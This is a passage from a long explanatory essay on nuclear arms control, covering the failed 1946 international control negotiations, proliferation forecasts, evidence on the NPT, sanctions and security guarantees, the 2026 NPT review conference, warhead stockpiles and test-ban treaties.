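Each government proposed a plan that required the other to take the first big risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have disclosed its uranium deposits early, while the United States kept its bombs and could go on making more. If the United States had then walked out, it would have had its arsenal and a better idea of what to attack. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have disarmed within months, and a Soviet Union that kept building in secret could have become the only nuclear power. Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its uranium and the state of its research, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

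Smaller, simultaneous steps might have helped, but the Soviet Union's concessions would have been harder to reverse. The United States could have rebuilt its bombs, since it would still have had the people who knew how. Once the Americans had learned where the Soviet mines were, the Soviet Union could not have made the locations secret again.

Baruch fought hardest over the veto, which probably mattered least to American security. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction would be war, and other states could go to war without a Security Council vote. Acheson, Wallace and the commentator Walter Lippmann all made similar objections to Baruch's position. By then Baruch had told the public so often that the issue was vital that he had little room to compromise. The Soviet Union had a better reason to care about the veto, because the United States and its allies dominated the United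 Nations, as the ten-to-nothing vote showed. Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any control body would in practice be American. Without a veto, such a body could have voted to punish the Soviet Union for minor or invented violations.

Inspection posed an extreme form of the dilemma that Coe and Vaynman describe. Stalin did not want foreigners investigating anything inside the Soviet Union. His fears had some basis, because American generals including Curtis LeMay favoured using force to stop the Soviet bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war. The United States held back from attacking partly because its planners had little idea where the Soviet nuclear facilities were, and inspectors would have found out. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have given the Americans enough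 information without seeming to threaten the survival of the Soviet state.

The longer the United States expected its monopoly to last, the more it stood to lose from a deal. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, usually predicted twenty years because he thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to build a bomb sooner. Yet Soviet economic output in 1946 was about 14 times the total cost of the Manhattan Project, according to a calculation that Zaidi and Dafoe credit to Carl Shulman. If international control had taken four years to set up, the United States would have given up sixteen years of monopoly by Groves's estimate but none by Bush and Conant's. The first Soviet test came four years after the first American one.

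### Secrecy, public opinion and experts

Groves's estimate had so much influence partly because few people could check it. It relied on a secret American effort to buy up the world's uranium, and when others disagreed he could point out that they had not seen the evidence. Secrecy rules had also kept Bush, Conant and the physicist Leo Szilard from making the opposite case properly during the war. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that secrecy seriously damaged American decision-making. In January 1946 one group of military planners drew up a war plan that called for 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked when he learned in 1947 how few there were. If he had known this in 1946, he might have thought the monopoly less valuable, but he might also have been more afraid to negotiate, in case the Soviet Union found out.

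Public opinion both helped and hindered international control. It helped commit Truman to the principle in late 1945, before Byrnes had tried to get anything in return. But in surveys that September, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, though 90% thought the country could not keep it for long. In October, 67% wanted the major countries to agree never to use atomic bombs in war, but only 17% supported control through the Security Council, the kind of institution that might achieve this. Support for cooperation fell after news of a Soviet spy ring broke in February 1946.

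The scientists were right about the most important facts when they warned that there was no single "atomic secret" to protect and that the Soviet Union would have a bomb within a few years. The most detailed plan also depended on them, especially Oppenheimer, who taught colleagues on the project about atomic energy before drafting the plan. But they had little influence over Truman, who called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after their first private meeting. They also had no effective response to the spy scandal or to Baruch's appointment, and they spent much of 1946 fighting over whether civilians or the military should run the American nuclear programme, which left them less time to study the international plan.

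Still, Zaidi and Dafoe are amazed that the idea got as far as it did. No government in the 1940s seriously discussed anything as intrusive for other weapons. They think a radical proposal can be taken seriously when a new technology is spectacular enough and ordinary politics has recently failed, as it had in the Second World War, but that its support may not last. The coalition for international control included people who believed in it and others, such as Baruch, who would accept it only if the United States made no substantial compromise. Some mainly wanted to appear to be dealing with the bomb and to have the Soviet Union blamed if talks failed.

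### Was agreement ever possible?

Truman was never fully committed to international control. He was interested enough to let his officials prepare a proposal, but by mid-1946 he had decided that concessions would not restrain the Soviet Union. His administration kept negotiating largely for propaganda. Summerscales quotes Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, who says Truman "wasn't really on board" with giving up the stockpile.

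The evidence about Stalin is thinner. David Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, recalled in an interview with the Nuclear Museum that before the late 1980s he had little to work from except official statements, vague military writings and what the American government chose to release. Historians have since obtained some of Stalin's correspondence, including cables with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, which Holloway discusses in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (2020). In October 1946 Skobeltsyn warned Molotov that the Soviet position looked weak because the country seemed to oppose any verification. Within weeks Stalin told an American journalist that "strict international control" was necessary, and he approved Molotov's proposal for permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system.

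Holloway does not read this as movement towards a deal. Stalin had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and he wanted to keep the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly. A reasonable-sounding alternative to the Baruch Plan served that purpose whether or not he expected anyone to accept it. Gromyko said some forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb.

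This testimony is important, but it is one man's recollection, and Gromyko added that Stalin understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. If Stalin wanted the bomb whatever the Americans did, the two countries were in something like a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance would have been useless. If he wanted it because he expected them to keep theirs, the situation was closer to an assurance game. Gromyko's remark fits both possibilities, and nobody tested which was true, because the United States never offered to disarm before the Soviet Union opened itself to inspection.

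People who see a missed chance concentrate on American mistakes. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that Soviet refusal was an essential part of the explanation of the failure, but he also blamed his own government for not approaching Soviet leaders directly at the highest level and for preaching openness while guarding its secrets. Wu criticises the American negotiators for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to Soviet needs. Summerscales adds that the Soviet government was cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal report before it rejected Baruch's version.

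These criticisms are fair, but they do not show that a better offer would have succeeded. Baruch made the plan harsher, but its basic imbalance was already in the original. Barnard and colleagues had also made control of raw materials the authority's first task, and they assured readers that the United States would remain "in a favorable position" if the plan broke down partway. A Soviet leader who objected to revealing his uranium first would have objected to both versions.

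A missed chance is more plausible in 1944 or the first half of 1945, when Stalin had not yet ordered the crash programme and the Americans had not yet shown what the bomb could do. Gromyko's judgement about the 1946 negotiations is weaker evidence of how Stalin would have responded to the earlier approach Bohr recommended. But the Soviet Union was already spying on the Manhattan Project, and Bohr had no detailed proposal for staging, verification or the disposal of weapons. An early approach might have reduced mistrust without settling any of the questions that later divided the two sides.

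Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. They doubt that better policymaking would have changed the result. They think drastic changes in circumstances might have, such as Stalin dying in 1945 and more accommodating successors taking over, far less conflict over Europe and Asia, or two powers with equal forces to trade away.

### What one failed negotiation can prove

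Roosevelt and Churchill heard an accurate warning of the arms race before the bomb existed, and American officials had a detailed plan for international control within eight months of Hiroshima. Foresight, expert advice and public alarm were therefore not enough to produce an agreement, at least under these conditions.

The case is much weaker evidence that agreement on such a technology is impossible. Conditions were about as bad as they could be. Only the United States had the weapon, its wartime alliance with the Soviet Union was collapsing, and it had no reliable way to find out what the Soviets were building. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the case is close to a single observation, since one large shock might have changed the outcome. They therefore recommend studying the many decisions within it more than the final result. Neither leader accepted a step that might have left his country exposed,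 but the same few men made most of the decisions, so they do not count as many independent failures.

Later history partly tests this explanation. If inequality and closed borders blocked agreement in 1946, rivals should have done better once those obstacles shrank. SALT I fits this, since by then satellites had made inspection easier and the United States and the Soviet Union had roughly comparable nuclear forces. But neither country offered again to put its whole nuclear industry under international ownership, and the inspection agency created in 1957 had far weaker powers than the authority Oppenheimer's group had designed.

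## Forecasts and counts: how many states built the bomb

The failure of international control left each government to decide for itself whether to build the bomb. Over the next three decades, most experts expected many governments to do so, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today. That is evidence of a successful response only if the number stayed low for some reason other than governments' lack of interest, since a government that never wanted the bomb didn't have to be stopped.

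### What the experts expected

In 1960 Denis Healey, who later became Britain's defence minister, wrote that "no country has resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it had the physical ability. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009) reviewed six decades of forecasts, using declassified American documents and studies in English. The overwhelming majority of forecasts from 1949 to 1964 treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable, and the most pessimistic forecasters seldom distinguished between countries that could build one and countries that wanted to. In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, scored countries on their technology and industry and concluded that 12 could produce two to four plutonium bombs within five years.

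Canada was already an exception to Healey's rule. The British writers Leonard Beaton and John Maddox estimated in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957 but was hostile to having its own. They thought the right incentives could also dissuade other countries from building one.

President Kennedy made the most famous forecast at a press conference in March 1963, when he said that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. A month earlier his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had sent him a more careful estimate. McNamara named eight countries that might get the bomb within a decade, and thought many more could follow if the cost fell by a factor of two to five. He rated China's motivation to build it as high, Israel's as moderate to high, West Germany's as moderate, and the other five countries' as low or unclear. Kennedy mentioned none of this, which by Yusuf's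 account heightened the fears of outside experts. McNamara's ratings were a better guide than Kennedy's number, though not a reliable one, since India and South Africa later built bombs despite being rated low or unclear.

China's first test in 1964 and India's in 1974 each caused new alarm. Beaton lost his optimism. In 1966 he predicted that eight more states could have the bomb by 1985, and 32 states in total by 1995, unless arms control changed the trend. In December 1975 the CIA listed ten countries with the potential and the incentive to develop nuclear explosives: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Iran, Libya, Pakistan, South Africa, South Korea, Spain and Taiwan. Its analysts thought the most realistic policy was to "delay and space out successive nuclear debuts".

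| Forecast | New or total nuclear-armed states | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| McNamara, February 1963 | Eight new ones within a decade | China and Israel by 1973, India and South Africa later; Australia, Germany, Japan and Sweden never |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | A total of 15 to 25 by the 1970s | No more than eight by the end of the decade |
| US intelligence, 1966 | Only India in the next several years | India tested in 1974, but Israel had secretly built a bomb in 1967 |
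| Beaton, 1966 | Eight new ones by 1985, a total of 32 by 1995 | Two of the eight, Pakistan and South Africa; a total of about eight in 1995 |
| CIA, December 1975 | Ten candidates, no fixed date | Pakistan and South Africa |

Yusuf notes that every country that built the bomb had appeared on at least one list of potential nuclear states. This is weak evidence that the forecasts were good, because the lists were long and the CIA's list of ten left out North Korea. American analysts expected the first Soviet test about four years later than it happened, and India's first test earlier than it happened. Almost nobody predicted that India would test again in 1998.

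### Counting programmes

Researchers who count nuclear programmes usually divide them into stages. Gartzke and Kroenig list exploring, pursuing, acquiring and possessing nuclear weapons, following data sets by Singh and Way and by Jo and Gartzke. Broadly, a government explores nuclear weapons when it authorises work on the option, pursues them when it decides to build one or develops equipment that has no other use, and acquires them when it has tested or assembled one.

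Ten states have built nuclear weapons: the nine that have them now and South Africa. At least eight others had weapons programmes without finishing a bomb, namely Argentina, Brazil, Iran, Iraq, Libya, South Korea, Syria and Taiwan. Others, such as Sweden and Australia, seriously considered building them in the 1950s and 1960s, and data sets sometimes differ on how far they went.

How often states have shown restraint depends on which states are counted. Nine of about 190 states have the bomb, but most of the 190 never had the means to build it. Robichaud estimates in Asterisk that two dozen countries without the bomb keep some of the capability as a hedge. Counting only those countries and the nine with the bomb gives nine out of about 33. Of the 18 states listed above as having had programmes, more than half got the bomb. Most of the restraint therefore took place before a programme was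 properly under way, and governments have been much less successful at stopping programmes that had started.

A count also gives every nuclear state equal weight. If the most pessimistic climate models are right, a war between India and Pakistan alone could kill billions of people, so two additional nuclear states in a dangerous region may matter more than ten elsewhere.

South Africa is the only country to have destroyed an arsenal it built itself. It gave up its six warheads in 1989, as apartheid was ending and its regional conflicts were winding down, so improved regional security may explain the decision as well as concern about nuclear danger does. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine had Soviet weapons on their territory when the Soviet Union broke up, and traded them for economic and security assistance. Russia's later invasion of Ukraine has probably made such trades less attractive to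 other countries.

### Mistaken forecasts and self-defeating ones

Some of the forecasts were wrong from the start. In 1960 the CIA judged that Australia, Belgium, Canada, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway and Switzerland would become able to build bombs but were not interested in doing so. Anyone who counted these countries as future nuclear powers exaggerated the danger, and the countries' later restraint is little evidence that policy succeeded. American analysts also exaggerated in cases where no policy can explain the error. In 1957 they predicted that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles in place by mid-1961. It had four, although no agreement limited such missiles at the time.

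The political scientist John Mueller puts more weight than most on states' lack of interest in the bomb. His 2009 book has a chapter on the "limited appeal and value" of nuclear weapons, and in another chapter he credits efforts to control their spread with "modest success".

But indifference cannot be the whole explanation, because many governments did start programmes. *Nicholas Miller*, Brown University's profile of a political scientist who studies the question, puts the number at nearly a dozen between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple since. The timing of this decline fits a response to the Indian test. Nuclear suppliers began to agree on export rules in 1974, and in 1976 the United States started to make military and economic support conditional on giving up the bomb. South Korea and Taiwan, both on the CIA's list of ten, had begun programmes and then held off because they did not want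 to damage their ties with the United States. These are the clearest cases of governments proving a forecast wrong by acting on the danger it described. The forecasts may have mattered less than the explosion in India, since Yusuf found periods when American policy was at odds with the secret estimates.

Pelopidas (2011) argues in *Oracles of Proliferation* that American experts and policymakers have long shared a "proliferation paradigm", a view of nuclear history that limits which policies they can imagine. Someone who assumes that states naturally want the bomb can easily give policy too much credit, because every state that does without it will look like a policy success. Potter likewise complains in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* that many predictions of a nuclear cascade, made after a series of setbacks for the NPT, drew little on research into why countries had renounced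 nuclear weapons.

### How governments limited the spread

A government considering the bomb can weigh the benefit of having it against the burden of getting it. Suppose a state puts the benefit at 10, on an arbitrary scale, and the burden at 4. If an ally promises to defend it, the benefit might fall to 6, which is still more than 4. If instead export controls raise the burden to 5 and the state expects sanctions that would add another 2, the total is 7, still less than 10. With all three restraints, the benefit is 6 and the burden is 7, so the state does better without the bomb. Robichaud describes the restraints as mutually reinforcing in this way. Because they work together, there may be no clear answer to how much each one contributed.

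Security guarantees reduce a state's need for the bomb because an ally promises to defend it, with nuclear weapons if necessary. After 1974 the United States repeated such promises to allies in Europe and Asia that did not build the bomb, and an ally that built one risked losing its protection. The Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions within the Warsaw Pact. Guarantees depend on the protected state believing that its ally would risk nuclear war on its behalf.

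The NPT and its safeguards partly address the fear that a neighbour is building a bomb. A member without nuclear weapons declares its nuclear material and facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and inspectors check that none of the material is missing. If neighbours can see that a state is complying, they have less reason to start their own programmes, as in the assurance game.

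The treaty was weak in its early years. Robichaud compares it to a white picket fence, more of a signal than a barrier. Early non-members included France, China, Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa. Membership grew from 46 to 91 countries by the 1975 conference, and has since reached 191. Inspectors looked only at what governments chose to declare. In the 1990s the IAEA learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme and that Romania and North Korea had secretly extracted plutonium. It responded with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and quicker access, but only in the roughly 140 states that have accepted it. Members may enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for civilian purposes, so a state can come very close to a bomb without breaking the rules.

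According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the American think tank CSIS, no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. That is true of finished weapons, but North Korea was already collecting plutonium before it left the treaty. Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that critics who treat North Korea simply as a failure of the treaty overlook how the treaty and the IAEA help to detect cheating. Their defence is fair but limited, because other governments knew about the danger in time to act and North Korea still got the bomb.

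Export controls make the work slower and more expensive. The hardest part of building a bomb is getting enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which requires specialised plants that many countries cannot easily build alone. The United States had helped spread nuclear technology in the 1950s through its Atoms for Peace programme. In 1974 exporters drew up a "trigger list" of items they would sell only if the buyer accepted IAEA safeguards on them. A group of supplier countries, first called the London Club and later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, added voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports, which governments then wrote into national law. A.Q. Khan, often called the father of Pakistan's bomb, evaded these controls with a sophisticated smuggling network. Yusuf finds that outside help was a major factor in proliferation over the long term.

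A state that still tries to build the bomb risks sanctions or military attack. The UN authorised sanctions against Iraq, Iran and North Korea, and Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007. Robichaud finds that sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments but deter others.

Robichaud thinks norms may matter more than any of these, because most governments no longer see nuclear weapons as useful for war or politics. Regional treaties reinforced this change. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco bans its members from making, acquiring, testing or possessing nuclear weapons, and all 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed it. Joining lets a government show its neighbours that it is not seeking the bomb, which helps them all avoid an arms race. The importance of a norm is hard to prove, though, because if a leader never seriously considers a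 weapon, there will be few documents explaining why.

### Did the treaty change anyone's mind?

Almost every country has joined the NPT, and very few members have sought the bomb. But governments with no interest in nuclear weapons had the least to lose by signing. In a hypothetical world of 100 states, suppose 20 want the bomb and will pursue it whether or not they sign. If 76 of the other 80 join and only 4 of the 20 do, then 5% of members will pursue the bomb, compared with 80% of non-members. The treaty would look extremely effective even though it had not changed any state's decision about the bomb.

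*Legalizing Nuclear Abandonment*, Fuhrmann and Li's study of all 109 states eligible to join regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, shows that this selection problem is real. States involved in military conflicts or with nuclear resources, which might be more tempted to build a bomb, were less likely to ratify the zone treaties. But states that expected future conflict with nuclear powers were more likely to ratify, so a lack of interest in the bomb was not the only reason for joining.

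CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, by R. Daniel Bressler, covers 13 statistical studies. Six found that NPT members were less likely to seek or get nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. There have been so few nuclear weapons programmes, and governments keep them so secret, that changing how a study dates or classifies a few of them can change its conclusion.

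Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to account for selection in a 2016 article. They used a model to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then matched members with non-members that had very similar estimates. Among these matched cases, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members.

Unmeasured factors would have to be quite strong to reverse such a large difference. But matching works only on things researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants the bomb has good reason to look like one that does not. Two countries might have similar economies, enemies and reactors while their leaders have quite different intentions. Bressler still considers the matched comparison the most credible statistical answer so far. He adds that the treaty might also restrain a new leader who regrets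 a predecessor's signature but finds it too conspicuous to expel the inspectors, an effect that simple comparisons miss.

### Guarantees, sanctions and failed programmes

*Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (Bleek and Lorber, 2013) combines a statistical analysis of many states with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s, and concludes that guarantees make the countries that receive them significantly less inclined to seek the bomb. Selection could distort this result in either direction. Countries that receive guarantees are often in danger and so more likely than most to want nuclear weapons, which would make guarantees look less effective than they are. But an ally may also insist that a country abandon its nuclear plans before receiving a guarantee, and the effect of the ally's other threats would then be attributed to the guarantee.

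*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), an article by Nicholas Miller, argues that sanctions look useless because of a selection effect. If the threat of sanctions works, a government that would suffer badly from them never starts a programme, so nobody has to impose any. The governments that do face sanctions are the ones that expected them and went ahead anyway, so judging sanctions only by those cases leaves out the governments that the threat deterred.

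To find the hidden successes, Miller (2014), in *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, compared states by how much they depended on the United States. After American sanctions policies began in the late 1970s, dependent states became less likely to pursue the bomb, even though the sanctions actually imposed were mostly ineffective. Miller attributes most of the decline in proliferation to this deterrent effect. From case studies of Pakistan and Taiwan, he concludes that a credible threat can also stop a running programme if the country is dependent and had underestimated the chance of sanctions. Julia MacDonald, a reviewer in a roundtable published by the international security forum ISSF, found Miller's emphasis on American sanctions convincing.

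The comparison is more informative than a simple before-and-after one, but the countries that depended most on the United States often also had its protection. South Korea appears as a success for both guarantees and sanctions, and it could be both, since a threat to withdraw American support works only on a country that has it. In the same years, the NPT was also gaining members and exporters were tightening their rules. Miller's evidence for a deterrent effect seems strong, but his estimate of how much of the decline it explains is less certain.

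Another statistical model, summarised by the Rising Powers Initiative, follows states as they move between having no programme, pursuing the bomb, acquiring it and turning back. In this model, the nonproliferation regime discourages states from starting but makes those that already have programmes less likely to reverse course. Selection may explain part of this too, because a government that starts in spite of the rules is probably unusually determined. It might also fear that admitting to a programme would bring punishment. Miller (2019) recommends that governments provide prompt and meaningful sanctions relief when a country makes a deal, and stop withholding it over unrelated disputes.

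The political scientist Jacques Hymans has a less flattering explanation for the slow spread of the bomb, which is that many programmes failed because rulers managed them badly. Building a bomb requires scientists and engineers to cooperate for years and to report problems honestly. A dictator can ruin the work by interfering, demanding quick results or promoting loyal people over competent ones. If Hymans is right, some of the forecasters judged correctly what governments wanted but overestimated their ability to build a bomb.

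Mismanagement plausibly explains why some countries that tried to get the bomb failed. It cannot explain why Germany, Japan and Sweden, which have capable scientists and well-run institutions, have no bomb. Export controls may make mismanagement matter more, since a country that can buy a complete plant needs good managers less than one that must build everything itself. To the extent that Hymans is right, the low number of nuclear-armed states is partly good luck, and mismanagement would not give the same protection against future technologies that are easier to build.

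### Cooperation or policing

Even if the restraints worked, they might show only that powerful states can discipline weaker ones. The NPT recognises five nuclear-armed states and sets no deadline for them to disarm. Argentina called the treaty "the disarmament of the disarmed", according to the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50*. *Durable Institution Under Fire* argues that the dominance of two superpowers, and later of one, largely sustained the features that made the treaty work, including its broad membership and enforcement. Heisbourg argues in *How Bad Would the Further Spread of Nuclear Weapons Be* that the international community never made stopping proliferation an overriding goal. He thinks governments underestimated how harmful earlier proliferation had been.

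Bressler sees the same treaty as the best historical example of many countries successfully cooperating on a hard problem. This view has some merit. Non-nuclear states gain when their neighbours stay non-nuclear, whatever the great powers want, and Latin American governments had their own reasons to create a regional zone. The great powers also enforced non-proliferation on both friends and enemies, and took on the defence of other countries to do so.

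The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the NPT during the Cold War, which is good evidence that rivals can cooperate on an extreme danger. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that humanity responds only when great powers gain, because the treaty let those powers keep their own weapons while making it harder for other states to get any. Their arms reductions are a better test of that claim.

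### The regime in 2026

The number of nuclear-armed states has not risen since North Korea became one, but several restraints on the spread of nuclear weapons are under strain. Iran is the most urgent case. Other governments caught it running a secret weapons programme, and the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. The United States and Israel have attacked its safeguarded nuclear facilities, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation responded to a further American attack on the country on 28 February 2026.

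The attacks may persuade some governments that a secret programme is too dangerous to start. Others may conclude that inspections do not protect them and could show an enemy what to bomb, which is the inspection dilemma again. Robichaud thinks that if Iran had patiently stayed within the rules until it was ready, it might already have succeeded.

Disputes over Iran also dominated the NPT review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. Members hold these conferences to check how well states are meeting their obligations and to agree on next steps. The final draft included the statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats quoted in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language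 and objected that the draft no longer included a passage condemning the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft forward because he saw no consensus.

This was the third failure in a row. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that the conferences should not focus on regional issues, since a regional issue caused each deadlock. Changing the agenda might not be enough, because Viet reported difficulties with more than one section of the 2026 draft. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions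 over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Russia's foreign ministry did not consider it a tragedy, according to RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). The immediate effects are limited, because members remain bound by the treaty whether or not they agree on a document. The consensus rule also lets a few governments block a text that most would accept, and delegates of all kinds kept expressing general support for the treaty. But a regime that took decades to strengthen needs a way to keep adapting, and three failures suggest the review conferences no longer provide one. By October the IAEA had reported Iran to the UN Security Council, and the Arms Control Association's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) described the review process as becoming irrelevant.

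Interest in nuclear weapons among American allies could do more damage than a missing document. Dalton (2026) reports that some officials, politicians and analysts in Washington, Seoul, Tokyo and Warsaw are again promoting the possible merits of "friendly" proliferation, often by asking casually whether it would be so bad if a particular ally had the bomb. Such talk is far from a weapons programme, and experts have predicted many cascades of proliferation that never happened. Those predictions failed partly because allies trusted the United States to defend them. In the numerical example above, an ally that loses this trust again values the bomb at 10, more than the total cost of 7, even with export controls and sanctions in place.

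## Warhead and treaty records: why arsenals shrank and are growing again

Non-proliferation rules mostly bind states that have no bomb. Cutting arsenals is a harder test because the owners must give up weapons they have already built and usually have to trust a rival to do the same. The nuclear-armed states did badly until 1986 and much better in the 1990s, but their usable arsenals have been growing again since 2017.

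### Two totals moving in opposite directions

The United States had a handful of bombs at the end of 1945. Historical estimates put the world's arsenals at roughly 300 warheads in 1950, 20,000 in 1960, 38,000 in 1970 and 55,000 in 1980. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running estimate by the Federation of American Scientists, puts the peak at about 70,300 in 1986 and the January 2026 total at 12,187, about 83% lower. Most of the decline happened in the 1990s.

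The total inventory of 12,187 warheads includes retired ones that are largely intact and have yet to be dismantled. The military stockpile, which excludes them, was 9,745.

| State | Military stockpile | Total inventory | Direction of the stockpile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 | Possibly rising |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 | Roughly stable |
| China | 620 | 620 | Rising |
| France | 290 | 370 | Stable, but the president ordered an increase in 2026 |
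| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 | Stable, but with a higher ceiling since 2021 |
| India | 190 | 190 | Rising |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | Possibly rising |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | Stable |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 | Rising |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 | Rising |

The stockpile reached a low of 9,272 in 2017 and has grown by 473 since, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). In the latest year it rose by 141, while L'Orient Today's *monitor sees concerning rise in deployed nuclear weapons* reports that the total inventory fell by 144, so the number of retired warheads must have dropped by 285. At that pace the remaining 2,442 would be gone in less than nine years, after which any growth in the stockpile would raise the total. SIPRI expects the total to start rising in the coming years, because Russia and the United States are dismantling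 old warheads more slowly while new deployments speed up.

The growth so far is small, about 5% since 2017, and some of it may reflect revised estimates rather than new warheads. In *World nuclear forces*, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate the latest annual rise at roughly 130 warheads. China accounts for about 20 of these, and part of the rest comes from new information that led them to raise their estimate for Russia. Most nuclear-armed states publish almost nothing about their stockpiles, so outside estimates could easily be off by a hundred warheads.

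### What the agreements limited

Moscow and Washington negotiated limits on things they could define and count, which left other things unrestricted. In the table, "strategic" means long-range weapons aimed at the other side's homeland, and "tactical" means shorter-range weapons meant for a battlefield or for use at sea.

| Agreement | What it limited | What it left free |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers and missile defences | Warheads per missile, and bombers |
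| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Missiles on ships and aircraft, and warheads taken off the banned missiles |
| START I, 1991 | 6,000 warheads each on 1,600 strategic missiles and bombers | Stored warheads and tactical weapons |
| Parallel withdrawals, 1991–92 | Most tactical weapons | Everything else, with no inspections |
| SORT, 2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each by the end of 2012 | Stored warheads, missiles and bombers |
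| New START, 2010 | 1,550 warheads each on 700 deployed strategic missiles and bombers | Stored warheads and tactical weapons |

SALT I left an important gap because it limited missile launchers but not warheads. Both sides had learned to put several warheads on one missile, each with its own target. A state with 1,000 single-warhead missiles could triple its warheads by putting three on each missile, without adding a launcher. Between 1970 and 1986 the world's arsenals nearly doubled, although tactical weapons accounted for part of the growth.

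New START counted warheads directly, but its limit of 1,550 covered less than half of either country's stockpile. It also counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Because of this rule, Kristensen and colleagues' estimates of deployed strategic warheads, 1,796 for Russia and 1,670 for the United States, are above the limit without implying that either side cheated.

No treaty has required a state to destroy a warhead under inspection. Even dismantlement is partly reversible, because the United States has kept about 20,000 plutonium cores from the warheads it took apart.

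### The test bans

Public pressure had its clearest success with the partial test ban treaty, which hardly affected the number of weapons. In the 1950s, fallout from atmospheric tests spread around the world, and researchers found radioactive strontium in milk and in children's teeth. American, British and Soviet negotiators tried to ban all tests, but the talks stalled over inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. In August 1963 they settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's borders.

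The 1963 treaty ended most of the fallout, although France and China did not sign and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. It did much less to slow weapons development, because the laboratories moved their tests underground, and most of the world's more than 2,000 nuclear explosions took place after the treaty. Governments had acted on a harm that anyone could measure and that was already reaching their own voters, which is close to the opposite of the delayed harm Rendall describes.

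A 1974 treaty capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, arguments over Soviet cheating still held it up in the US Senate under Reagan. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans nuclear explosions of any size. It has 188 signatures, according to *The CTBT at 30* (2026), a speech by Arms Control Association director Daryl Kimball. But it cannot enter into force until nine more states ratify it, including the United States and China. Russia ratified it in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century.

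The current dispute is about explosions too small to detect easily. The United States accuses China of setting off an explosion in June 2020 with a yield of 10 tons, less than a thousandth of the Hiroshima bomb's. In October 2026 Christopher Yeaw, a senior American arms control official, argued that the treaty's monitoring system cannot verify a ban on tests this small, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026). His argument has some merit, but the treaty also provides for on-site inspections, which cannot begin until the remaining states, including the United States, ratify it.

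In 2023 Jill Hruby, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, suggested that the United States, Russia and China take radiation detectors to one another's underground experiments to confirm that none of them produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. In May 2026 Britain, France and the United States proposed talks on similar measures. President Trump has threatened to resume American testing, although Kimball said in September that the administration had taken no active steps to do so that year.

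### Why the numbers fell

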